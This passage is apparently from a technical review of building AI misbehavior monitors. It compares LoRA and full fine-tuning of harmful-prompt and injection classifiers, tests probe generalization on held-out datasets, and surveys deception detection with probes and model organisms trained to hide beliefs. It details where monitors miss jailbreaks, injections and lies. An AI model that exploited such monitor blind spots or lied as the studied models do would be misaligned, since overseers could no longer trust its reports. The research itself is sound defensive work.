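Generating the verdict as a word instead of using a classification layer made little difference to either training method, but training the decoder to give a reason after the verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points, from 78.7% to 82.7%. With full fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.6%, which could be chance. Ministral 3 8B, an open model, wrote the one-sentence reason for each training prompt after seeing the human label. Alderete and colleagues had predicted that a longer answer would be harder for LoRA to learn.

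The network gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict, and an operator can save compute by stopping the network after one word. The improvement must therefore come from training on the reasons. To find out what produced it, the researchers retrained the LoRA decoder with other sentences in place of the reasons.

| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
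|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | – |
| The same empty sentence every time | 78.2% | None |
| A reason for another prompt | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% |

The empty sentence stated only that the text had been read and that the same sentence followed every verdict. It was as long as an average reason, so longer answers alone don't help. The decoder learned to reproduce it within a few hundred steps, and after that it contributed almost nothing to training.

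The partial gain from training on reasons written for other prompts is harder to explain. Alderete and colleagues point out that these sentences stayed unpredictable and so kept contributing to the loss until the end of training. They suggest that LoRA may depend on this continuing signal more than full fine-tuning does, but they haven't tested this.

Some of the 4.0-point gain from training with reasons may only make up for a poor learning rate. The gain is 2.33 points (90% interval 1.15 to 3.52) over the decoder trained without reasons at half the preset rate. The researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, so the gain when both are well tuned is unknown.

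### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues also tested the networks on ToxicChat's real user prompts and on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, many of them reworded in the style of a jailbreak. OR-Bench has 655 toxic prompts and 15,000 harmless ones that look harmful, such as a request for a scene about a scientist's hypothetical experiments. In the table, the first three result columns give balanced accuracy, and the last two give the share of prompts flagged. The bottom three rows are for Ministral 3 8B, which the researchers only prompted.

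| Monitor | Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless flagged | OR-Bench, toxic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Encoder, full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Decoder with classification layer, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% | 78.4% |
| Decoder with classification layer, full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% | 72.4% |
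| Decoder with generated word, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder with generated word, full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Decoder with reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Decoder with reason, full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% |
| Prompted 8B, generated word | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% | 94.7% |
| Prompted 8B, with reason | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 93.1% |
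| Prompted 8B, comparing the scores of the two words | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 2.6% | 94.7% |

Every trained network did worse than the prompted model on WildJailbreak, and the decoders without reasons did little better than chance. The trained networks flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3%. An operator who looked only at the Aegis scores would have chosen almost any trained network over the 8B model.

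Raising the threshold would not fix this, because the trained networks were also worse at ranking prompts. The next table gives AUROC for the networks with a classification layer, calculated from the differences that Alderete and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.869 |
| Encoder, full | 0.927 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
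| Decoder, LoRA | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.835 | 0.653 |
| Decoder, full | 0.896 | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.664 |
| Prompted 8B | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.994 |

When the researchers set each network's threshold to match the 8B model's recall on OR-Bench, the networks flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless prompts. This doesn't prove that training caused the weakness, because the 8B model is also about twenty times larger, comes from a different family and may have seen the test collections during its own training.

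Full fine-tuning usually did better than LoRA on the unfamiliar prompts. It was ahead in ten of twelve comparisons between otherwise identical networks on WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Its AUROC on the three collections was higher in all six comparisons. The clearest case is the encoder on WildJailbreak, which had a lead of 5.8 points and a standard deviation across seeds of only about 3. The false alarm rates on OR-Bench are much less certain, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points. The fully fine-tuned decoders without reasons also caught fewer toxic prompts there, so their lower false alarm rates came partly from flagging fewer prompts overall.

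These results are evidence against a simple rule that more adaptation reduces robustness, which some researchers expect because full fine-tuning can distort what a network learned earlier. But they don't establish that more adaptation improves robustness. All the scores on unfamiliar prompts come from the preset learning rates, which suited full fine-tuning and put LoRA at a disadvantage. Alderete and colleagues report no such scores at the tuned rates, and they didn't keep the trained weights, so getting those scores would mean training the networks again. That would be cheap, since all the project's computing, including follow-ups, cost $88.60.

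Even a trivial change to the prompts can alter the comparison. Converting the Aegis test prompts to capital letters lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points. Full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA grew to 6.25 points on the encoder, but LoRA moved ahead by 2.88 points on the decoder with a classification layer.

The study doesn't include a frozen probe, the option that takes the least compute, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of fine-tuning is better than a probe. It also covers only one training dataset, networks with 400 million parameters, and labels for prompts alone. Larger networks might behave differently, and a deception monitor has to learn to recognize a different kind of evidence.

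### Equal accuracy from different weights

LoRA's reputation for preserving what a model already knows comes largely from a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting, or how much general ability the model lost. After training on programming instructions, a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9% on three general tests, compared with 41.4% for the fully fine-tuned model. But LoRA often learned less. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

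In a separate monitor, forgetting matters only if the lost knowledge would have helped with unfamiliar prompts.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, showed that the two methods can reach the same accuracy through different changes to the weights. They broke each weight matrix down into a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ is the strength of its component. The researchers compared the strongest directions after training with all the directions in the original matrix. In models trained with LoRA, some strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, were nearly at right angles to every original one. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even when both methods were equally accurate on the task.

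Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting. When they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix of one network to 70% of its strength, accuracy on the task stayed the same and forgetting fell by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. In most of their experiments LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it developed many intruders and forgot more.

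They found another exception when they trained a network on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each task. LoRA then lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, an older encoder. LoRA lost an average of 0.6 points on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning lost 19.9. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it must have learned less in the first place.

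The learning rate also affects how LoRA and full fine-tuning compare. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models at many learning rates and measured both how much they learned and how much they forgot. For every LoRA model trained from GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned model that learned at least as much and forgot less, provided it used the same optimization method as the original training. Results with Llama-2-7B were similar. When they compared the methods only at the rate that gave each its best score on the new task, they reproduced the 2024 finding that LoRA forgets less. Lowering the rate can make full fine-tuning forget less too.

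Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruder dimensions should appear. An adapter BA with scale factor s creates one in a layer when

s·σ₁(BA) > θ

where σ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest component and θ is a threshold calculated from the layer's original weights. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers they measured, although intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted. Full fine-tuning avoids them because it spreads its change over hundreds of directions. In two models, the strongest of these was 100 to 200 times below the threshold.

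The same LoRA settings can be harmless in one model and damaging in another. With Mistral-7B, 91% of the layers had intruders. Halving the learning rate cut this to 27% and removed about three quarters of the forgetting, without reducing accuracy on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B, which already had few intruders, halving the rate made little difference.

None of these researchers measured intruder dimensions in a misbehavior monitor. Their results make it plausible that LoRA's high preset rate contributed to its weaker scores on unfamiliar prompts in the Ettin study, but nobody has tested this.

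### A tuning procedure

1. Keep the base network, training examples, output format and test prompts the same for both methods.

2. Apply LoRA to every linear layer. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapting only the attention matrices gave worse results than adapting only the other large matrices, even with about the same number of trained weights. Record the rank and the scale factor, since the learning rate depends on them.

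3. Try at least six learning rates for each method, with several seeds per rate. Start full fine-tuning at a rate known to work for similar networks and LoRA at ten times that rate, then go well below and above both. If the best result is at either end of the range, extend it. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate matters much more than tuning the batch size, which can stay small or moderate.

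4. Choose the rates on validation data. Alderete and colleagues had first run a LoRA search on the test prompts and found gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points. Picking the best of five rates on those prompts could have produced 1.03 points by chance alone.

5. Include unfamiliar prompts and harmless look-alikes in the validation data, from sources that the final test doesn't use. If several rates do about equally well, the lowest is the safer choice, given the evidence on forgetting.

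6. Decide what difference would matter, then retrain at the chosen rates with new seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when results vary by a standard deviation σ, each method needs about 2(2.8σ/d)² runs. For a difference of 1 point, that means 63 runs at the variation LoRA showed before tuning and only 7 at the variation it showed afterward.

7. Compare recall at the false positive rate the service can accept, not just balanced accuracy, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

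If LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well, a builder can choose between them on practical grounds. LoRA needs less memory for training, and a server can keep many adapters for one base network, which suits an operator who wants separate detectors for harmful requests and injected instructions. Thinking Machines found that LoRA can run out of capacity on very large datasets, so a builder with far more than 29,000 examples should also test higher ranks. LoRA's savings hardly matter for a single small monitor, and full fine-tuning is less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate.

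## Testing the monitor on kinds of data it was not trained on

Testing a monitor on datasets left out of its training estimates how well it will do on unfamiliar applications, languages and attack styles. The same test can show whether more adaptation helps or hurts.

### Holding out whole datasets

A builder with K datasets trains K monitors, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each monitor on the dataset it was not trained on. The builder sets the threshold before looking at the test dataset and reports the result for each dataset separately. These K monitors are used only for evaluation, so the deployed monitor can be trained on all the data.

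Fomin applied the hold-out part of this procedure to 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned earlier was for Llama-3.1-8B. On three other models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

The results behind these averages vary widely. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. It flagged 0.4% of one set of harmless instructions and 17.4% of ordinary Enron emails. It caught 98.9% of the injected instructions in the InjecAgent dataset, while the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

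Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed on any of them alone. A builder can instead report recall on the attack datasets and the false positive rate on the harmless ones.

The held-out dataset also has to differ in substance from the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and when Fomin left both out of training, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A builder should therefore hold out similarly made datasets together. Some harmless prompts also appeared in more than one dataset, so the builder should remove duplicates first.

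Design choices can also leak information from the test. When Fomin moved the Llama probe four tokens later in the prompt, recall on one set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%, while recall on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%. A builder who picks the position with the best held-out scores is tuning on the test data. Fomin chose layers and positions this way when comparing models, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. To avoid tuning on the test data, a builder can repeat the hold-out procedure within each training set and use those inner results to choose the layer, the other settings and the threshold.

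### Thresholds that fail on new data

A monitor can rank new prompts fairly well and still be useless at its old threshold. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of XSTest prompt absent from training, and 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from OR-Bench.

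Tsatsos then set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because they gave those prompts lower scores. An operator without labels for the new data would see fewer alarms and might conclude that fewer prompts were unsafe.

At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only ordinary harmless prompts would not have revealed the high false positive rate.

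### Asking the model to classify the input first

A builder can sometimes improve a probe's performance on new data without training the model's weights. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to label the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model writes an answer. The instruction changes what the model computes, and so what the probe can detect.

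The 29 added tokens need not affect the user's answer. A language model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so the serving software can run the added tokens from that point, record the probe's score, discard the additions and return to the user's message.

David and Fomin used up to 2,000 prompts from each of 13 datasets, nine with malicious prompts and four with only harmless ones. They held out whole datasets and compared every set of malicious prompts with the same pool of harmless ones. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried an unrelated fact about the ocean, a request to read the message carefully, and a request to classify the input as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant.

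The table shows the average change relative to a probe with no added text. Changes in recall, measured at a 1% false positive rate, are in percentage points, and changes in AUROC are in hundredths.

| Added text | Llama 8B, AUROC | Qwen 9B, AUROC | Gemma 12B, AUROC | Llama 8B, recall | Qwen 9B, recall | Gemma 12B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
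| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking for a malicious or benign label raised AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for meaningless letters instead raised it about as much, so David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more than the names of the classes. But on Llama, naming the classes made a large difference to recall, and asking for letters gave lower recall than giving no instruction.

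Averages are not enough, because they can hide large effects on single datasets. On Llama, the request to read carefully raised AUROC by 8.7 points on one dataset and lowered it by 19.4 on another, but the average change was only −0.4 points.

Even with the best instruction, the probes still miss a lot, with average recall at a 1% false positive rate of 50% on Llama, 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen. David and Fomin read these values off the curves for the held-out data, without fixing a threshold beforehand, so an operator using a threshold chosen earlier could get worse results.

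Choosing a different layer may also provide some of the gain. David and Fomin tested probes that combine many tokens, including a MultiMax probe. When the MultiMax probe read Gemma's layer 47, adding any of the texts raised its AUROC from 0.908 to at least 0.950. At layer 40, it scored 0.956 with no added text and 0.970 with the malicious or benign instruction. So switching layers, without adding text, gave most of the improvement seen at layer 47. But for the probe that reads a single token, the instruction helped equally at both layers.

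On Gemma, the added text seems to help by making different attacks look more alike. For each source of attacks, the researchers computed the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. Without added text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a request to classify, the average cosine was 0.90, so a direction learned from some attacks worked better on others. Llama's and Qwen's directions already transferred well without added text.

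### Why training more weights can hurt

If the model's features are already good, training them on a narrow set of examples can make them worse for everything else. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved this for a two-layer linear network. The lower layer B turns an input x into features, and the upper layer v, called the head, turns the features into a prediction:

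prediction = vᵀBx

A linear probe trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both v and B.

The proof assumes that the correct answer is a linear function of good features and that pretraining has brought B close to those features. The training examples cover only some directions of the input space, and the new data also extend in others. The head starts at zero or at random values, and training follows gradient flow on the squared error, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

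A model with two inputs illustrates the mechanism. It predicts v(b1·x1 + b2·x2), and the correct answer is x1 + x2. Pretraining has produced perfect features, b1 = b2 = 1, and v starts at 0. The only training example is the point (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1.

Training the head alone gives v = 1, which is right for every input.

Full fine-tuning minimizes (v·b1 − 1)², and the weights change at the rates

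dv/dt = 2(1 − v·b1)b1, db1/dt = 2(1 − v·b1)v, db2/dt = 0

The weight b2 never moves because x2 is zero in the training example. Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b1 gives the same right-hand side, so v² and b1² grow at the same rate and their difference stays at its starting value:

v² − b1² = −1

Training stops when v·b1 = 1. Substituting b1 = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v² = (√5 − 1)/2 and v ≈ 0.786.

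| What is trained | v | b1 | b2 | Prediction at (1, 0), correct answer 1 | Prediction at (0, 1), correct answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything at once | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Head first, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training example by strengthening b1, so v stays below 1. The prediction at (0, 1) depends on v and the unchanged b2, so it is too low. In a monitor, x1 might stand for signs of harm in English and x2 for signs of harm in another language. After fine-tuning on English alone, a threshold of 0.9 would catch the English case and miss the other.

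Training the head first avoids the problem. Once v = 1, the error on the training example is zero, so the second stage changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues' general theorem gives a lower limit on the fine-tuned network's error on new data. When the pretrained features are good enough, this limit stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help.

The assumption of good features is essential. Suppose pretraining had produced b2 = 2 instead of 1. The head trained alone would then predict 2 at (0, 1), while full fine-tuning would predict 1.57, which is closer to the correct answer of 1. If the training data also included the point (0, 1), full fine-tuning could correct b2 and fit both points exactly, while the best head trained alone would predict 0.6 and 1.2.

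### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. For example, they trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They chose the learning rate for each method using images like those used in training. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar kinds of images | New kinds of images |
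|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten new test sets. The two exceptions were built to closely resemble the training images. Fine-tuning also did better on new images, 71% to 66%, when the network had weaker pretrained features. Both kinds of exception are consistent with the theory.

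Fine-tuning did only a little better when its stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the new images, which a builder could not do in practice. It reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

The measured changes in the features fit the theory less well. In the two-input example, fine-tuning leaves the unfamiliar direction unchanged, but in one of the real networks, the features of new images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Training the head first reduced both changes by a factor of roughly 20. The results support training the head first more strongly than they support the exact mechanism the theory proposes.

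### How far this carries over to monitors

With the perfect features of the example, a probe that fits its training data would also work on new datasets. Fomin's and Tsatsos's probes lose accuracy on new datasets, so probes on frozen language models do not have such features. Freezing the model's weights prevents distortion of its features, but the probe can still learn shortcuts or dilute a short attack in a long text.

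Some of the features that help a classifier detect attacks also seem to identify the source of a prompt. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, and they changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One method, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source, raised recall on email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

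Fomin also trained a small neural network on the same frozen activations. It has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe, and its AUROC on held-out data was 0.841, compared with 0.912. This is weak evidence that more training hurts, because average accuracy across the datasets was nearly equal, at 79.7% compared with 80.6%. The AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it also falls if their scores are on different scales. Feature distortion can't explain the result because the activations stayed frozen.

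Fully fine-tuned text detectors also fail on these datasets. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it caught just 8% of injections hidden in outside text. Deepset's detector caught nearly all of these injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The two detectors and the probes were all trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The Ettin study held the training data constant and found that full fine-tuning usually did better than LoRA on unfamiliar prompts, although the learning rates favored full fine-tuning.

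The head's initial weights may explain part of the difference between studies. Kumar and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to a new head with random weights. A monitor that answers by generating "safe" or "unsafe" uses the language model's existing output layer, which may already be close to a good solution. In that case, fine-tuning should distort the features less, but none of these studies tests this in a monitor.

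### Rules with exceptions

Even with fixed features, a readout can make systematic errors on new cases if the training data contain exceptions to a rule. Cheng and Lippl (2026) studied this with rankings in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. A model learns that each of nine teams beats the next one down, except that the sixth team beats the fourth. It then has to predict the results of matches that were not in its training data.

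Their theory covers a linear readout trained with a penalty on large weights. For a new match between teams j and k, the readout's score is the difference between two learned ranks, r_j − r_k. For a match in the training data with the label y, which is 1 or −1, the score is

m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), where m = α/(α + 1/c)

Here c is larger when the penalty is weaker, and α measures how much the features represent a pair of teams as a unit. At α = 0, the features represent the teams separately, so the readout learns a ranking but can't memorize the exception. At α = 1, the features represent each pair as unrelated to every other pair, so the readout memorizes everything but learns no ranking.

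Between these extremes, the readout can do both, but the exception also shifts the ranks of other teams. If α is too high or the penalty too strong, the readout wrongly predicts that the seventh team beats the third. A stronger penalty, which builders often use to prevent overfitting, can therefore cause errors on new cases.

Cheng and Lippl then trained language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on such rankings, using a linear readout, LoRA or, for the two smaller models, full fine-tuning. All three methods made errors of the predicted kind. LoRA generally did worst, but the researchers used untuned default settings and trained it for 10 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the readout and 100 for full fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence against LoRA, because the learning rate alone can change such comparisons considerably.

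The results also apply only indirectly to monitors. The new matches involve familiar teams, while a monitor has to handle unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Cheng and Lippl also point out that their theory doesn't cover effects that depend on changing the features, such as the distortion Kumar and colleagues describe. But monitors do learn from exceptions, such as harmless requests that look harmful, so a builder should choose the penalty using held-out datasets.

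### Training a monitor's head first

Head-first training is easy to add to a monitor. The builder trains a linear probe on the activations that the classification layer will use, copies the probe's weights into that layer, and then trains the rest of the network. The same approach works with LoRA, whose adapters change nothing at the start of training.

One detail can spoil the copy. Many probes first standardize each activation h_i by subtracting its mean μ_i and dividing by its standard deviation σ_i. A classification layer without that step needs the converted weights

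w′_i = w_i/σ_i and b′ = b − Σ_i w_i·μ_i/σ_i

which give the same scores on the raw activations.

The second stage will still change the features somewhat. In the two-input example, training stops completely because it uses squared error and the fit is perfect. Monitors are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero because the predicted probability never quite reaches 1. The builder should save a copy of the monitor before the second stage and test both versions on the held-out datasets.

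Training a linear probe with each dataset held out in turn takes minutes, but Fomin warns that doing the same with fine-tuning could be prohibitive. With 17 datasets, six learning rates and five random seeds, a single fine-tuning method needs 510 training runs. Putting similar datasets into five groups and holding out one group at a time reduces this to 150. Grouping also makes the test stricter, because the training data no longer includes datasets similar to the test data.

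## Detecting deception

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request because it depends on what the model believes. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so a reader can usually label it from the text. But if a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the same words could be a lie or a mistake, depending on whether the model believes another year is correct.

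### When a false statement is a lie

A model can mislead people without trying to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably just responding as trained, much as an opossum plays dead by reflex, and not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector of deliberate deception might rightly ignore such responses, so a test that counts them as deception can make a good detector look bad.

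Role-play also makes labels uncertain. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding an underground facility. The president asks the agent about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction.

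A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning. They think the prompt changed its belief about itself, in which case the claim was an error and not a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for knowing falsehoods, which they divide by how a researcher can establish what the model believes. In a contextual falsehood, the evidence is in the conversation, such as a tool result that the model then contradicts. In an introspective falsehood, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's answers to the same question without pressure. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because one label works for every competent model.

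Published labels can contain many errors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, checked a set of supposed lies in which Llama-3.3-70B answers dangerous science questions wrongly under pressure. They asked a second model, trained not to refuse, whether it agreed with the answers marked as correct. The second model disagreed in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. It makes mistakes too, but with this much disagreement, a detector may score low on the dataset because the labels are wrong.

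### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Most training sets contain lies that the model was prompted to tell, but operators mainly worry about lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact and then a question about it. Some system prompts instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. A language model then labeled which answers were deceptive.

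Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The difference was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

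Luikham also computed the direction from honest to deceptive activations in each setting. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common, but most of each direction is specific to its setting. Some of that difference comes from how the prompts were built, since the cosine rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two settings. The experiment covered only one model and used artificial scenarios.

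### How researchers obtain lies

| Source of the lies | Evidence that the model believes otherwise | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The same statement after an honest or a deceptive instruction | The instruction | A probe may detect role-play or the instruction |
| Statements that contradict the conversation | The conversation itself | The lies may be unlike those the monitored model would tell |
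| Pressure to abandon an answer | Consistent answers without the pressure | The pressure may change the belief, or the model may take it as an instruction |
| Fine-tuning a model to hide a goal or fact | The training, and behavior that depends on the hidden goal or fact | The model may have learned only to deny it |
| Models trained to censor political topics | Correct answers on other attempts | The topics are narrow |

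Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues argue that most existing ones offer little evidence that they hold the beliefs they are supposed to hold. One that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time on new tasks. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. They then tested some of these organisms on tasks that use the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models acted on the intended gender in 78% of such cases.

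Censored models tell lies that no researcher designed. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they must have known the facts. Asking a censored model to classify its own answers detected lies nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and needed less computation.

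### Probes trained on instruction pairs

Much of this research starts from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They gave a model each factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations to distinguish which instruction preceded the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false, so it has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

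The probe transferred well, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately failing an evaluation. It reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores an answer by the average of its token scores. When they set the threshold from these averages instead, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

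Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and got a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The probe scored 0.984 when a prompt told the model to lie in a persuasion game, but 0.374 on a part of MASK, where it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson, the probe flagged a truthful admission of a fault, perhaps because lying would have suited the role.

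### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs have near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets when the threshold flags 1% of ordinary answers.

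In the hardest dataset, models are asked whether they know the answer to a dangerous question, and most of their lies are false denials. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. A probe trained the same way on the middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

A high AUROC on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues removed this shortcut by comparing only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials with exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer."

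To detect these lies, they measured whether the model knew the answer. They took 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, and placed the same denials after every question. They then subtracted the average activation after the unanswerable questions from the average after the answerable ones to get a direction for "knows the answer", without using any lies written by the model. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of the four models, narrowly on one and not at all on the last.

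These detectors are still far from usable alone. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught at least half of the lies on any of the four models.

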